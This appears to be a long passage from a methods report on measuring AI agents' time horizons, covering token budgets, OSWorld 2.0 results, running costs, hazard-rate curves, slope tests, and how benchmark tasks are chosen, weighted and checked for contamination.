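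An evaluator can measure an agent's score at many token budgets by running the agent once at the largest affordable limit, recording how many tokens it had used when it succeeded, and counting the successes that would have fitted within each smaller limit. This works if the agent doesn't know the limit and so can't adapt to it. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it. If an agent scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million, the score is rising by 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so the 43% is a lower bound on what the agent can do. They treat a rise of less than one point as a sign that the score has nearly leveled off.

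Every published score should come with the token limit, the kinds of token it covers, and any limits on steps, time and money. The evaluator should also state how many answers an agent could submit and whether the agent learned which were right.

### Human time, steps and success on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 lets readers compare human time with both steps and success on the same tasks. Annotators estimated that the median task would take a skilled user about 1.6 hours. Yuan and colleagues grouped the tasks into three levels by human time, and separately into three levels by the average partial score of five models. They called a task hard for agents if this score was below 0.3 and easy if above 0.7.

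| Difficulty for people | Human time | Share of tasks also hard for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Over 2 hours | 76.3% |
| Medium | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Easy | Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |

Longer tasks are more often hard for agents, but many short ones are hard too. Only 11.1% of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for agents. In one booking task, the user has to close an advertisement that moves around the screen. A person does this easily, but an agent works from a still picture of the screen, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks. The group of easy tasks is small, though, since about 70% of all tasks take over an hour. The percentages reported for this group are consistent with as few as nine tasks, in which case one task would change the share by 11 points.

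Steps follow human time more closely. Agents averaged 150 steps or fewer on 20.8% of the tasks that are easy for people and on none of the hard ones. The share of tasks that took 301 to 450 steps was 18.9% for easy tasks and 42.9% for hard ones. But even the best agent completed only 20.6% of tasks, so these counts mostly describe failed runs. They show that agents work for longer on long tasks, but they don't measure how many steps those tasks require.

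Yuan and colleagues conclude that time-horizon trends from software apply only partly to general computer use. Rates of full completion fit those trends better than partial scores do. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks under 45 minutes, no model completed more than 10% of tasks between 137 and 163 minutes, and none completed a task longer than that. If the short tasks take about half an hour, METR's typical slope of 0.6 would predict a success rate of about 7% at two and a half hours. Computer use differs from software mainly on the short tasks. Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite, but its successor, Opus 4.7, fails more than three quarters of computer tasks that take people less than 45 minutes.

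### Fees and running costs

A client who offers $5,000 for a job presumably expects more work than one who offers $100. On SWE-Lancer, the benchmark of freelance software jobs, METR found no significant correlation between a job's price range and the success of o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. This surprised METR, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as other software benchmarks on which human time predicts success. A result from one older model is weak evidence, but evaluators would need to show that price predicts newer models' success before using it as a scale of difficulty.

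Fees can still measure the value of the work. SWE-Lancer reports an earn rate, the share of the total fees that a model would have earned. If an agent completes nine of ten $100 jobs and fails a $5,000 job, it completes 82% of the jobs but earns 15% of the fees. Both figures are useful even if the $5,000 job isn't the hardest.

The cost of running an agent helps determine whether it is worth using. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out that METR's graphs of ever longer tasks leave out what agents cost to run. On OSWorld 2.0, a person paid $100 an hour would cost about $160 for the median task. An attempt by Opus 4.8 with batching costs $72, but only 20.6% of attempts succeed, so each completed task costs about $350. GPT-5.5 costs about $196 per completed task, and MiniMax M3, a cheap model that completes only 4.6% of tasks, costs about $52. The least capable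 of the three is the cheapest per success, so a ranking by cost can be the reverse of a ranking by ability. The tasks that agents complete are also mostly shorter than the median, so a person would charge less than $160 for them, and somebody has to be paid to check which attempts succeeded.

Cost per success also depends on the budget. AISI and the security company Irregular found that it first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that fail anyway. DeepSeek v4 Flash's cost per success rose on Cybench when its limit went from $0.80 to $2.10. Each additional success cost about four and a half times the average for earlier ones. A company might stop at the lower limit, but an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities shouldn't, because many attackers could afford to spend more. AISI's hacking runs cost only about $10 on average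 at 50 million tokens.

A large bill also doesn't show that an agent did a lot of work. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of code changes they submitted rose by only about 10%. The researchers recommend using token spending for nothing more than tracking resources.

### Length of video and code

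On video benchmarks, the length of a video has little effect on how hard it is for models to answer questions about it. METR reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on Video-MME when the videos were under 2 minutes and 67.4% when they lasted 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. On LVBench, length barely affected success. On LongVideoBench, models usually did worse on videos of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds.

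One possible explanation is that most of a long video is irrelevant to the question. METR tested this by running GPT-4o-mini, another 2024 model, on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that contain the answer. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. At that rate, ten doublings, from one second to 17 minutes, would lower success by only about 9 points.

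METR suspects that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. A viewer can tell what color a car is in the opening scene from the same few seconds, whether the film is short or long. But a viewer counting how often a door opens has to watch the whole film, and each extra minute is another chance to make a mistake. Length could be a reasonable measure of difficulty for questions that require watching everything, but not for a benchmark that mixes both kinds of question.

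Counting lines of edited code has a similar problem. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) describes the number of lines edited as a common measure of difficulty, but argues that agents also struggle to understand the code they have to edit. For example, a bug that takes a day to find may need only a one-line fix. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks that require more editing also take more effort to understand, so we can't tell from that benchmark which of the two causes failures. On ProjDevBench, the complexity of the code was only weakly related to agents' scores.

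### Choosing a count for the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable count |
|---|---|
| Roughly ordering tasks of very different lengths when nobody has timed them | Fewest tokens in any successful run, with the number of agents and attempts |
| Comparing how efficiently two agents work | Total tokens or cost, on tasks that both complete |
| Stating the conditions behind a score | Limits on tokens, steps, time and money |
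| Estimating delays when an agent has to wait for a screen or website | Steps, with the batching rule |
| Deciding whether to use an agent or a person | Cost per success, including the cost of checking |
| Estimating the value of the work an agent can do | Share of total fees earned |
| Planning how much a model must read or watch | Length of the material |

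## Testing whether the unit predicts what AI finds hard

Human completion time predicts AI failures well on some benchmarks and poorly on others, so an evaluator has to test how well it does so on each task suite before quoting a horizon. The same tests work for any other unit.

### Why longer tasks should be harder

A long task usually has more steps than a short one, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will complete 82% of 10-step tasks, 50% of 34-step tasks and 13% of 100-step tasks. Length matters less if the agent notices and fixes its mistakes, or if people are slow for reasons that don't apply to AI. For example, long calculations take people a long time by hand but take a computer almost none.

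On METR's first suite, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. Different models also tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.73 between their results. But part of the relationship between human time and success comes from an abrupt drop in success between the single-step questions and the longer tasks. Hamilton (2026), who reanalyzed METR's data, also notes that length and difficulty are too closely linked in the data to separate. Models may fail at long tasks because of the length itself, or because the long tasks in the suite also need more skill.

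### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule. For every minute that a person would need for a task, an agent has the same chance of failing. It then doesn't matter how anyone divides up the work, because completing a one-hour task is exactly as likely as completing six ten-minute tasks in a row. If S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, this means that S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any two lengths. The only falling curve with this property is an exponential one:

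S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Here T is the 50% horizon. It works like a half-life, since each additional T of human work halves the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task by doing a day's work twice.

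The half-life also determines every other horizon. Setting S(t) equal to a success rate p gives

t = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

If an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon, or half-life. Its 90% horizon is about a seventh of the half-life, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted the agents' results roughly as well as METR's success curve, with one parameter per agent instead of two.

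People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than they would at a constant failure rate. METR's baseliners succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. They still succeeded more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine people of different ability.

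### Failure rates that seem to fall

Hamilton tested the rule with a Weibull curve, which medical researchers use when a risk changes over time. It adds a shape k to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1, and rises if k is greater than 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and people had about 0.37. More capable models had lower failure rates overall than weaker ones, but their values of k were no lower.

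This analysis changed Ord's mind. A curve with an extra number always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone would not have been decisive. But k was significantly below 1 for every single model, and Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a half-life. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the three curves give these success rates:

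| Human completion time | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's success curve (slope 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |

The last two columns are too similar to tell apart using METR's data. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others. The choice of curve hardly affects the 50% horizon, but it matters a lot at high success rates. This agent's 99% horizon is about 3 minutes on METR's curve and about half a minute on the Weibull curve. Ord mentions a 20-fold difference. An evaluator would need thousands of easy tasks to find out which curve is right, since both predict very few failures on them.

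### What happens within a task

The curves above come from comparing short tasks with long ones. Nobody followed the agents through a single task to see when they failed, so the curves don't show whether the failure rate falls during a task. If it does, a company could check an agent's work closely at the start and less closely later. With k at 0.6, an agent that had got through the first 10 hours of a 20-hour task would have a 70% chance of completing the rest, compared with 50% under a constant rate.

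*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same falling curve. For example, half the tasks of every length might be easy for an agent, with a half-life of 40 hours, and the other half hard, with a half-life of 1 hour.

| Human completion time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 50% | 74% |
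| 4 hours | 93% | 6% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 87% | 0.4% | 44% |
| 16 hours | 76% | 0% | 38% |

The failure rate is constant within every task. If all the tasks were equally hard, a success rate of 50% at 4 hours would fall to 25% at 8 hours and 6% at 16. The average success rate falls much more slowly because the agent already fails nearly all the hard tasks at 4 hours, so it has few successes left to lose on them. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that agents become more reliable as they work. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original proposal.

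The problem affects most published horizons. Zhao proves that any METR success curve could come from a mix of constant failure rates if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, which meets this condition. A fitted k is also only a lower limit on the value within tasks, so a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant failure rates, the fitted k was 0.53, lower than the values Ord had found convincing.

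Running an agent several times on each task helps show whether tasks of the same length are equally hard for it. If the agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks and they are all equally hard, two runs on the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If it always solves half of them and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, whereas independent runs with the success rates predicted from task length would have agreed about 60% of the time.

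These double successes can also indicate whether the failure rate changes within a task. Two runs of a one-hour task involve as much work as one run of a two-hour task. If the failure rate is constant and the mix of difficulties is the same at both lengths, the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the chance that the long run succeeds. A higher chance of double success suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, and a lower one suggests that it falls.

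When Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's data, no analysis showed a falling failure rate. The main analysis suggested a rising rate for 9 of the 10 strongest models on the enlarged suite. But this result disappeared when Zhao analyzed the tasks with human timings separately from those with estimated lengths, and Zhao has not identified the cause.

The test also assumes that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. This may not be true if the longer task comes with a larger project to read. Zhao checked the assumption on a chain of calculations in which each step used the previous result and the next numbers from lists in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second model's success rate on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points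 when the chain grew from 48 to 96 steps. The longer lists in the prompt were the largest single cause of the drop for both models.

Results from two small models on one artificial task can't show how much this matters for software work. An evaluator can find out by checking whether each run is still correct at fixed points, and by building short and long versions of some tasks that begin the same way. Without such data, a success curve can help predict whether an agent will complete a task, but not when it is most likely to go wrong.

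### The slope test

The simplest test of a unit is how steeply success falls as tasks get larger in that unit. When METR compared time horizons across domains, it excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half the models had a slope β below 0.25. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by exp(β), or 1.28 at the cut-off. The average slope on METR's own suite was about 0.6.

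| Slope | Increase in odds of failure per doubling | Success at 8 hours if it is 50% at 1 hour | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.82 times | 14% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.28 times | 32% | 47 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 43% | About 15,000 |

With a slope of 0.1, the agent does almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, so the fitted horizon could be anything from minutes to years depending on the success rate the evaluator chooses.

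The cut-off of 0.25 is a rule of thumb, and a benchmark can fall on the wrong side of it by chance. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks once each and succeeds on about half. The 95% confidence interval around a slope of 0.25 runs from about zero to just over 0.5 if the task lengths typically differ from their average by one doubling, but only from about 0.15 to 0.35 if they typically differ by three. An evaluator should therefore report the interval and treat a benchmark with a narrow range of lengths as untested unless it has many more tasks.

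Errors in the recorded task lengths can also make a good unit fail the test. The measured slope is roughly the true slope multiplied by the share of the variation in recorded lengths that is real. If the true lengths have a spread of one doubling and the estimates are as inaccurate as those of METR's researchers, that share is about 30%, and a true slope of 0.6 will appear as 0.18. With a spread of three doublings, the share is 80% and the slope will appear as 0.48. So an evaluator should time people on a sample of the tasks before concluding that human time doesn't predict AI success.

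Multiple-choice questions need a further correction for guessing. With four options, a model that knows nothing will still be right about 25% of the time, even on the longest questions. If the formula doesn't allow for this, the slope will look too shallow. METR adds the chance of a correct guess to the formula.

The test requires results for individual tasks, or at least for groups of tasks of different lengths. When a developer publishes only an overall score, as many do, METR assumes a slope of 0.6. The choice of slope can greatly change the horizon. If a model scores 90% on tasks that all take people 30 minutes, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 6 hours 20 minutes, while a slope of 1.2 gives about 1 hour 47 minutes.

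### When the best models reach the ceiling

A unit can predict difficulty well for weak models but poorly for strong ones. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that experts timed themselves answering. METR found that success on it seemed to depend strongly on human time for GPT-4 Turbo, an older model with a low score, but only weakly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored close to the maximum. The slopes relating success to human time were uncertain because there were few questions and the times didn't vary much, but METR saw the same weakening on the video benchmark Video-MME. On METR's own suite and on LiveCodeBench, though, the slope was similar for models of different ability.

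Faulty questions are one possible reason. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions at each length, and a model answers all the others correctly. It will score about 95% at every length, so its slope will be zero and its horizon undefined. A weaker model will still fail more of the long questions, so its slope will look normal. METR suggested analyzing which models solve which questions to find out whether such faults explain the low slope of o3-mini, another model with a high score.

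The evaluator should check whether the questions that the best models get wrong are faulty. If most are, correcting them may raise the slope or leave too few failures to measure it. In the second case, the benchmark can show that a model is beyond its range but not how far beyond.

### Predicting success on new tasks

A slope measured on one set of tasks may not hold for others, so a stricter test is to predict results on tasks left out of the fit. METR (2026) removed one task family at a time, fitted a model's curve to the remaining tasks, and compared the predictions with the model's results on the removed family. Removing single tasks would have been too easy a test, because the fit would still have included nearly identical tasks.

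METR tried several curves, and the one that predicted best gave every model the same slope, so the differences between slopes fitted to each model separately seem to be mostly noise. With a shared slope, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is the same for every model, so an unusually large gap between one model's two horizons is weak evidence that it differs from the others.

An evaluator can also compare the predictions with ones that ignore the unit. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of short and long tasks, and an agent completes 90% of the short ones and 10% of the long ones. Predicting its overall rate of 50% for every task gives a Brier score of 0.25, while predicting 90% for short tasks and 10% for long ones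 gives 0.09. If human time barely improves the score on new task families, it isn't useful for predicting success on that suite.

### How difficulty changes with human time

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of METR's enlarged suite and the results of 26 models. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve f, which can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others but never fall:

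log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. Each model has its own a, which represents its ability, while b and f are the same for all models. The curve f is a spline, a series of simple curves joined smoothly. METR had tried a separate spline for each model, but these predicted no better than the curve with a shared slope. With one shared spline, the fit can use the results of all 26 models to find its shape.

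The researchers' second method also estimates a latent difficulty for each task, as in item response theory. A task's difficulty is the sum of f at its human time, an amount shared by its family, and an amount of its own, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Repeated runs of one task agree more often than independent runs would, so the method doesn't treat eight runs of a task as eight separate pieces of evidence.

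To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They used 12 measures of accuracy, combining four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Both new methods did better than the curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures, and that curve did better than METR's usual one on 11. The improvement came mainly from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the three fits were nearly the same.

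This is because f is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI on average, while outside it difficulty rises fairly steadily with length. The way human times are measured may partly explain this. Reading instructions and submitting answers take up much of the time on tasks this short, so differences in length may have little to do with the work itself.

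Suppose each doubling of human time reduces the log odds of success by 0.05 between 2 and 30 minutes, and by 0.6 above 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours are both 3.3 doublings.

| Change in 50% horizon | Required increase in log odds | Required increase in odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 0.17 | 1.2 times |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 2.0 | 7.3 times |

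A model with a 3-minute horizon would succeed on 46% of 30-minute tasks, so a slight improvement would raise its horizon to 30 minutes. It would then succeed on only 12% of 5-hour tasks and would need a much larger improvement to reach 50% of those.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend two plots for finding such problems. The first shows each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI, with the curve f drawn through the points. Human time predicts difficulty well if the curve is steep and the points lie close to it. They compare the curve with a reference line on which human time explains half the variation in difficulty. Where the curve is flat, differences in length don't predict difficulty. A point far above the curve is a task much harder for AI than expected for its length, like many of the short computer tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0*.

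The second plot shows each model's estimated chance of success at seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, with models in order of release. If human time is a good predictor, the lines for different lengths are well separated. On METR's suite, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes almost touch, while those for 1, 4 and 16 hours are further apart. The plot is especially useful to readers who want to know a model's chance of completing an eight-hour task, because they don't have to calculate it from a horizon and a slope.

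Evaluators need to repeat both plots whenever they add longer tasks. Beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again or start to rise faster, and a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal either change.

### Human time across ordinary jobs

Most evidence for human time as a unit comes from software, mathematics and science. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested it on 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in their jobs. GPT-4 had judged that a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time on each task. The researchers wrote up to two examples of each task and had five of 41 models answer each example. People with experience of the work estimated how long it would take and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes.

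Success fell only slightly as human time increased. A tenfold increase reduced the log odds of success by 0.27, which lowers a success rate of 60% by 6.6 percentage points. The slope per doubling was 0.08, a third of METR's cut-off. In about half of the 22 job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The steepest slope, for personal care and service, was only 0.12. Computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.09, so the kind of work can't fully explain the difference from METR's suite.

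Using the same method on the data of Kwa and colleagues, the researchers found that the log odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, or 0.33 per doubling. This is less than METR's average of 0.6, probably because they fitted one curve to strong and weak models together, but it is still four times as steep as their own result. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks made little difference. Errors in the workers' time estimates could flatten the slope, but the estimates would have to be off by a median factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Estimates by METR's researchers are off by a median factor of about 2.

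The way the models worked may explain more. They received all the necessary information in the prompt and gave a single written answer of at most 700 words, without opening files or using software. Suppose a report takes someone three days because they have to collect figures from several departments. If the prompt already includes the figures, the model does only a small part of the job, and the human time may have little to do with how hard the rest is. Reviewers also judged the answers by reading them, and could miss mistakes that an automatic test or a later user would find. The study is therefore good evidence against using human time to rank the difficulty of tasks that models answer in writing from a prompt, but weaker evidence about agents that do the whole job.

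The results also show how misleading a horizon can be when the slope is shallow. The leading models' success rates rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year between mid-2024 and late 2025, but the length of task they could complete at any given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.08, raising the success rate from 60% to 62% doubles the horizon. With METR's slope of 0.6, the success rate would have to rise from 60% to 73%. Mertens and colleagues note that an almost flat curve could produce an extremely short doubling time with almost no improvement, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

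### What to report when a unit fails

If the slope is too shallow for most models, the evaluator should report success rates instead of horizons. METR recommends this for benchmarks on which the length of a video or the price of a job doesn't predict success. Mertens and colleagues also report the time for the failure rate to halve, which was between 2.2 and 2.8 years depending on the length of the task. This measure is easy to apply and is still meaningful when the slope is zero.

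If the slope is too shallow only for the best models, the other models' horizons may still be sound. The evaluator can keep those horizons and report the best models' scores as percentages, with a note that they are near the ceiling. Assuming a normal slope for the best models would produce a long horizon based on a few remaining failures.

If a scale is good except for a flat stretch, the evaluator can still rank models by horizon, but should publish their success rates at fixed lengths and avoid calculating a doubling time from models whose horizons lie in that stretch. METR also recommends a spline for measuring horizons at higher success rates when there are enough tasks.

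If models agree on which tasks are hard but human time doesn't predict which ones those are, the evaluator can report each model's ability from item response theory without converting it into hours. Nguyen and Fithian did this for METR's suite and found that the abilities, after rescaling, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's graph may therefore show accurately how models' abilities have grown, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. The evaluator can also plot the tasks' estimated difficulties against an expert's rating or the number of steps to see whether either predicts them better than human time does.

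Evaluators should choose the tests and cut-offs before they see the results. Otherwise they could decide whether to keep a benchmark with a slope of 0.2 based on whether its horizons fit the expected trend.

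## Choosing which tasks go on the scale

An agent may complete nearly all hour-long tasks that involve fixing code but almost none that involve clicking through websites. A horizon therefore applies only to a particular kind of work. Evaluators have to decide what their tasks should represent before they decide how many to include.

### Horizons in different domains

In July 2025, METR estimated 50% horizons on nine existing benchmarks from several domains.

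| Domain | Best 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Based on driving time between failures | About 20 months |

Horizons grew fastest on practice versions of the AIME mathematics contest, where they doubled about every 3 months. Computer use was about two years behind software. The 50-fold gap between them is 5.6 doublings, which take 23 months at four months each.

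Poor tools may explain part of that gap. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents were also far behind on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying text instead of a picture of the screen, so better clicking alone might not have closed the gap.

These figures are a year and a half old, and the models tested are obsolete. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate on the short tasks in OSWorld 2.0 implies a 50% horizon of only 6 to 8 minutes, if those tasks typically take half an hour and the slope is 0.6. That is roughly a hundredth of its predecessor's horizon on METR's suite. The tasks differ from those in the original OSWorld, so this doesn't show whether the gap has changed, but the gap is still very large. Hacking is at the other extreme, with the best models reaching an 80% horizon of about 14 hours on AISI's tasks when given large token budgets,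 compared with about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 on METR's suite.

METR's comparison also leaves out most ordinary work. Management and nursing are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and the benchmarks test few of the skills those jobs require. METR adds that people may create benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect AI to improve soon, which would make progress look faster than it is in other domains.

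Putting several domains in one suite doesn't solve the problem. An agent might have a horizon of 10 hours on software and 6 minutes on computer use, with a slope of 0.6 on both. If half the tasks at every length are software, the agent completes half of all tasks at a length of 1 hour. If three quarters are software, that length rises to about 4 hours 45 minutes. Neither figure describes what the agent can do in either domain, and the evaluator could get almost any figure between 6 minutes and 10 hours by changing the mix. Reporting a horizon for each domain is better. If a single number is unavoidable, the mix should match some real body of work, such as the tasks that a company's engineers did last month.

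### How many tasks at each length

METR's enlarged suite has 66 of the single-step questions called SWAA, 157 HCAST tasks and 5 RE-Bench tasks. They range from about a second to more than 20 hours, which is 16 doublings, so an even spread would put 14 tasks in each doubling. If an agent always solves half the tasks of a given length and never solves the others, its measured success rate at that length will depend heavily on which tasks the evaluator happened to write:

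| Tasks of that length | 95% margin around a success rate of 50% |
|---|---|
| 14 | 26 percentage points |
| 50 | 14 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 percentage points |

With a slope of 0.6, an error of 26 points corresponds to almost two doublings of the horizon. The error in the final horizon is smaller because the success curve combines results from tasks of all lengths. METR still considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction. Running the agent more times on the same tasks would hardly reduce this uncertainty.

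To measure this uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws a random selection of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at each task, and recalculates the horizon each time. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval. This interval accounts for chance in which tasks METR wrote, but not for the possibility that all the tasks are cleaner or easier to score than real work.

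Tasks close to an agent's horizon are the most useful for estimating it. The information from one task is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a 10-hour task gives about 6.5 times as much information as a 15-minute task, on which the agent succeeds 96% of the time. A 40-hour task still gives 70% as much as a 10-hour one, and it will become more useful as models improve. So new tasks should mostly be longer than the best model's current horizon.

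Evaluators still need some short tasks to find the slope, but they should read the record of every failure on those tasks before fitting the curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there make it shallower. METR tested the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A five-minute task with a broken test can therefore lengthen a model's 50% horizon.

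A LessWrong essay of December 2025, *How to game the METR plot*, objected that only 14 tasks in METR's first suite took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the best models that year. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR has since enlarged the suite. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the new version added tasks that take humans longer and removed flawed ones, which made estimated progress faster. Having more tasks makes the horizon harder to influence by accident, but a developer can still train on the same topics.

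### Weighting similar tasks

Counting every task equally gives too much weight to families with many versions of one idea. Suppose a suite has five families of 8-hour tasks, one with 16 tasks and four with a single task each. An agent that solves all 16 related tasks and none of the others scores 80%, even though it solved tasks from only one of the five families.

| Weight of each task | Weight of the large family | Agent's success rate |
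|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 80% |
| 1 / √(family size) | 4 | 50% |
| 1 / family size | 1 | 20% |

METR uses the middle rule. Equal weights would be right if results on related tasks were independent, and equal weights for families would be right if one task's result determined all the others. Between these extremes, a family of n tasks is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent tasks, where ρ is the correlation between results within the family. For 16 tasks, METR's rule corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, and for 4 tasks to 0.33. An evaluator with results from many models can estimate the correlation instead of assuming it, though the estimate will be poor for small families.

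Weighting the tasks can't make up for a lack of variety. If all the 20-hour tasks in a suite are about training neural networks, a 20-hour horizon on that suite measures skill at training neural networks.

### Public and private tasks

If a task's solution is on the internet, a model may have seen it in training. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 34 (15%) have public instructions and solutions, which are accompanied by a request not to train on them. METR recalculated every model's horizon without these tasks. Most 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, and some rose. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

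The obvious suspicion is that Opus 4.6 had memorized the answers. METR compared its results with those of Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks that the older model didn't always solve. Neither model ever solved one of them. These are the others:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a formula that fits data (HCAST) | 0% | 83% |
| Training a chat model by reinforcement learning (RE-Bench) | 0% | 100% |
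| Solving programming contests in Rust (RE-Bench) | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment (RE-Bench) | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embedding (RE-Bench) | 50% | 100% |

When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, because RE-Bench consists of optimization tasks and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at those in general. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, so removing the public tasks also removes this whole type of work. The drop in the horizon could therefore be due to either memorized answers or a real strength in optimization.

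A few tasks can matter a lot. In METR's data, each RE-Bench task is its own family, so each has a full weight of 1. Together they weigh more than a family of 20 tasks, and they are all 8 hours long, close to the horizon of Opus 4.6.

An evaluator could test whether a model has memorized public tasks by writing a private version of each one, with the same kind of goal and a similar length but different data and a different solution. A model that solves the public task but fails the private version has probably memorized something. Keeping some tasks public is still worthwhile because it lets outsiders check the scoring.

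### Clean and messy tasks

Most benchmark tasks have a clear goal, a fixed environment and a quick way to check the answer. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as a resource the agent can use up, a need to coordinate with others in real time, or a novel situation. The average task had about 3 of these features and none had more than 8. By their count, writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

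Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the task set. This suggests that messiness shortens horizons without slowing their growth. However, all the tasks tested were fairly clean, and writing a research paper falls outside their range.

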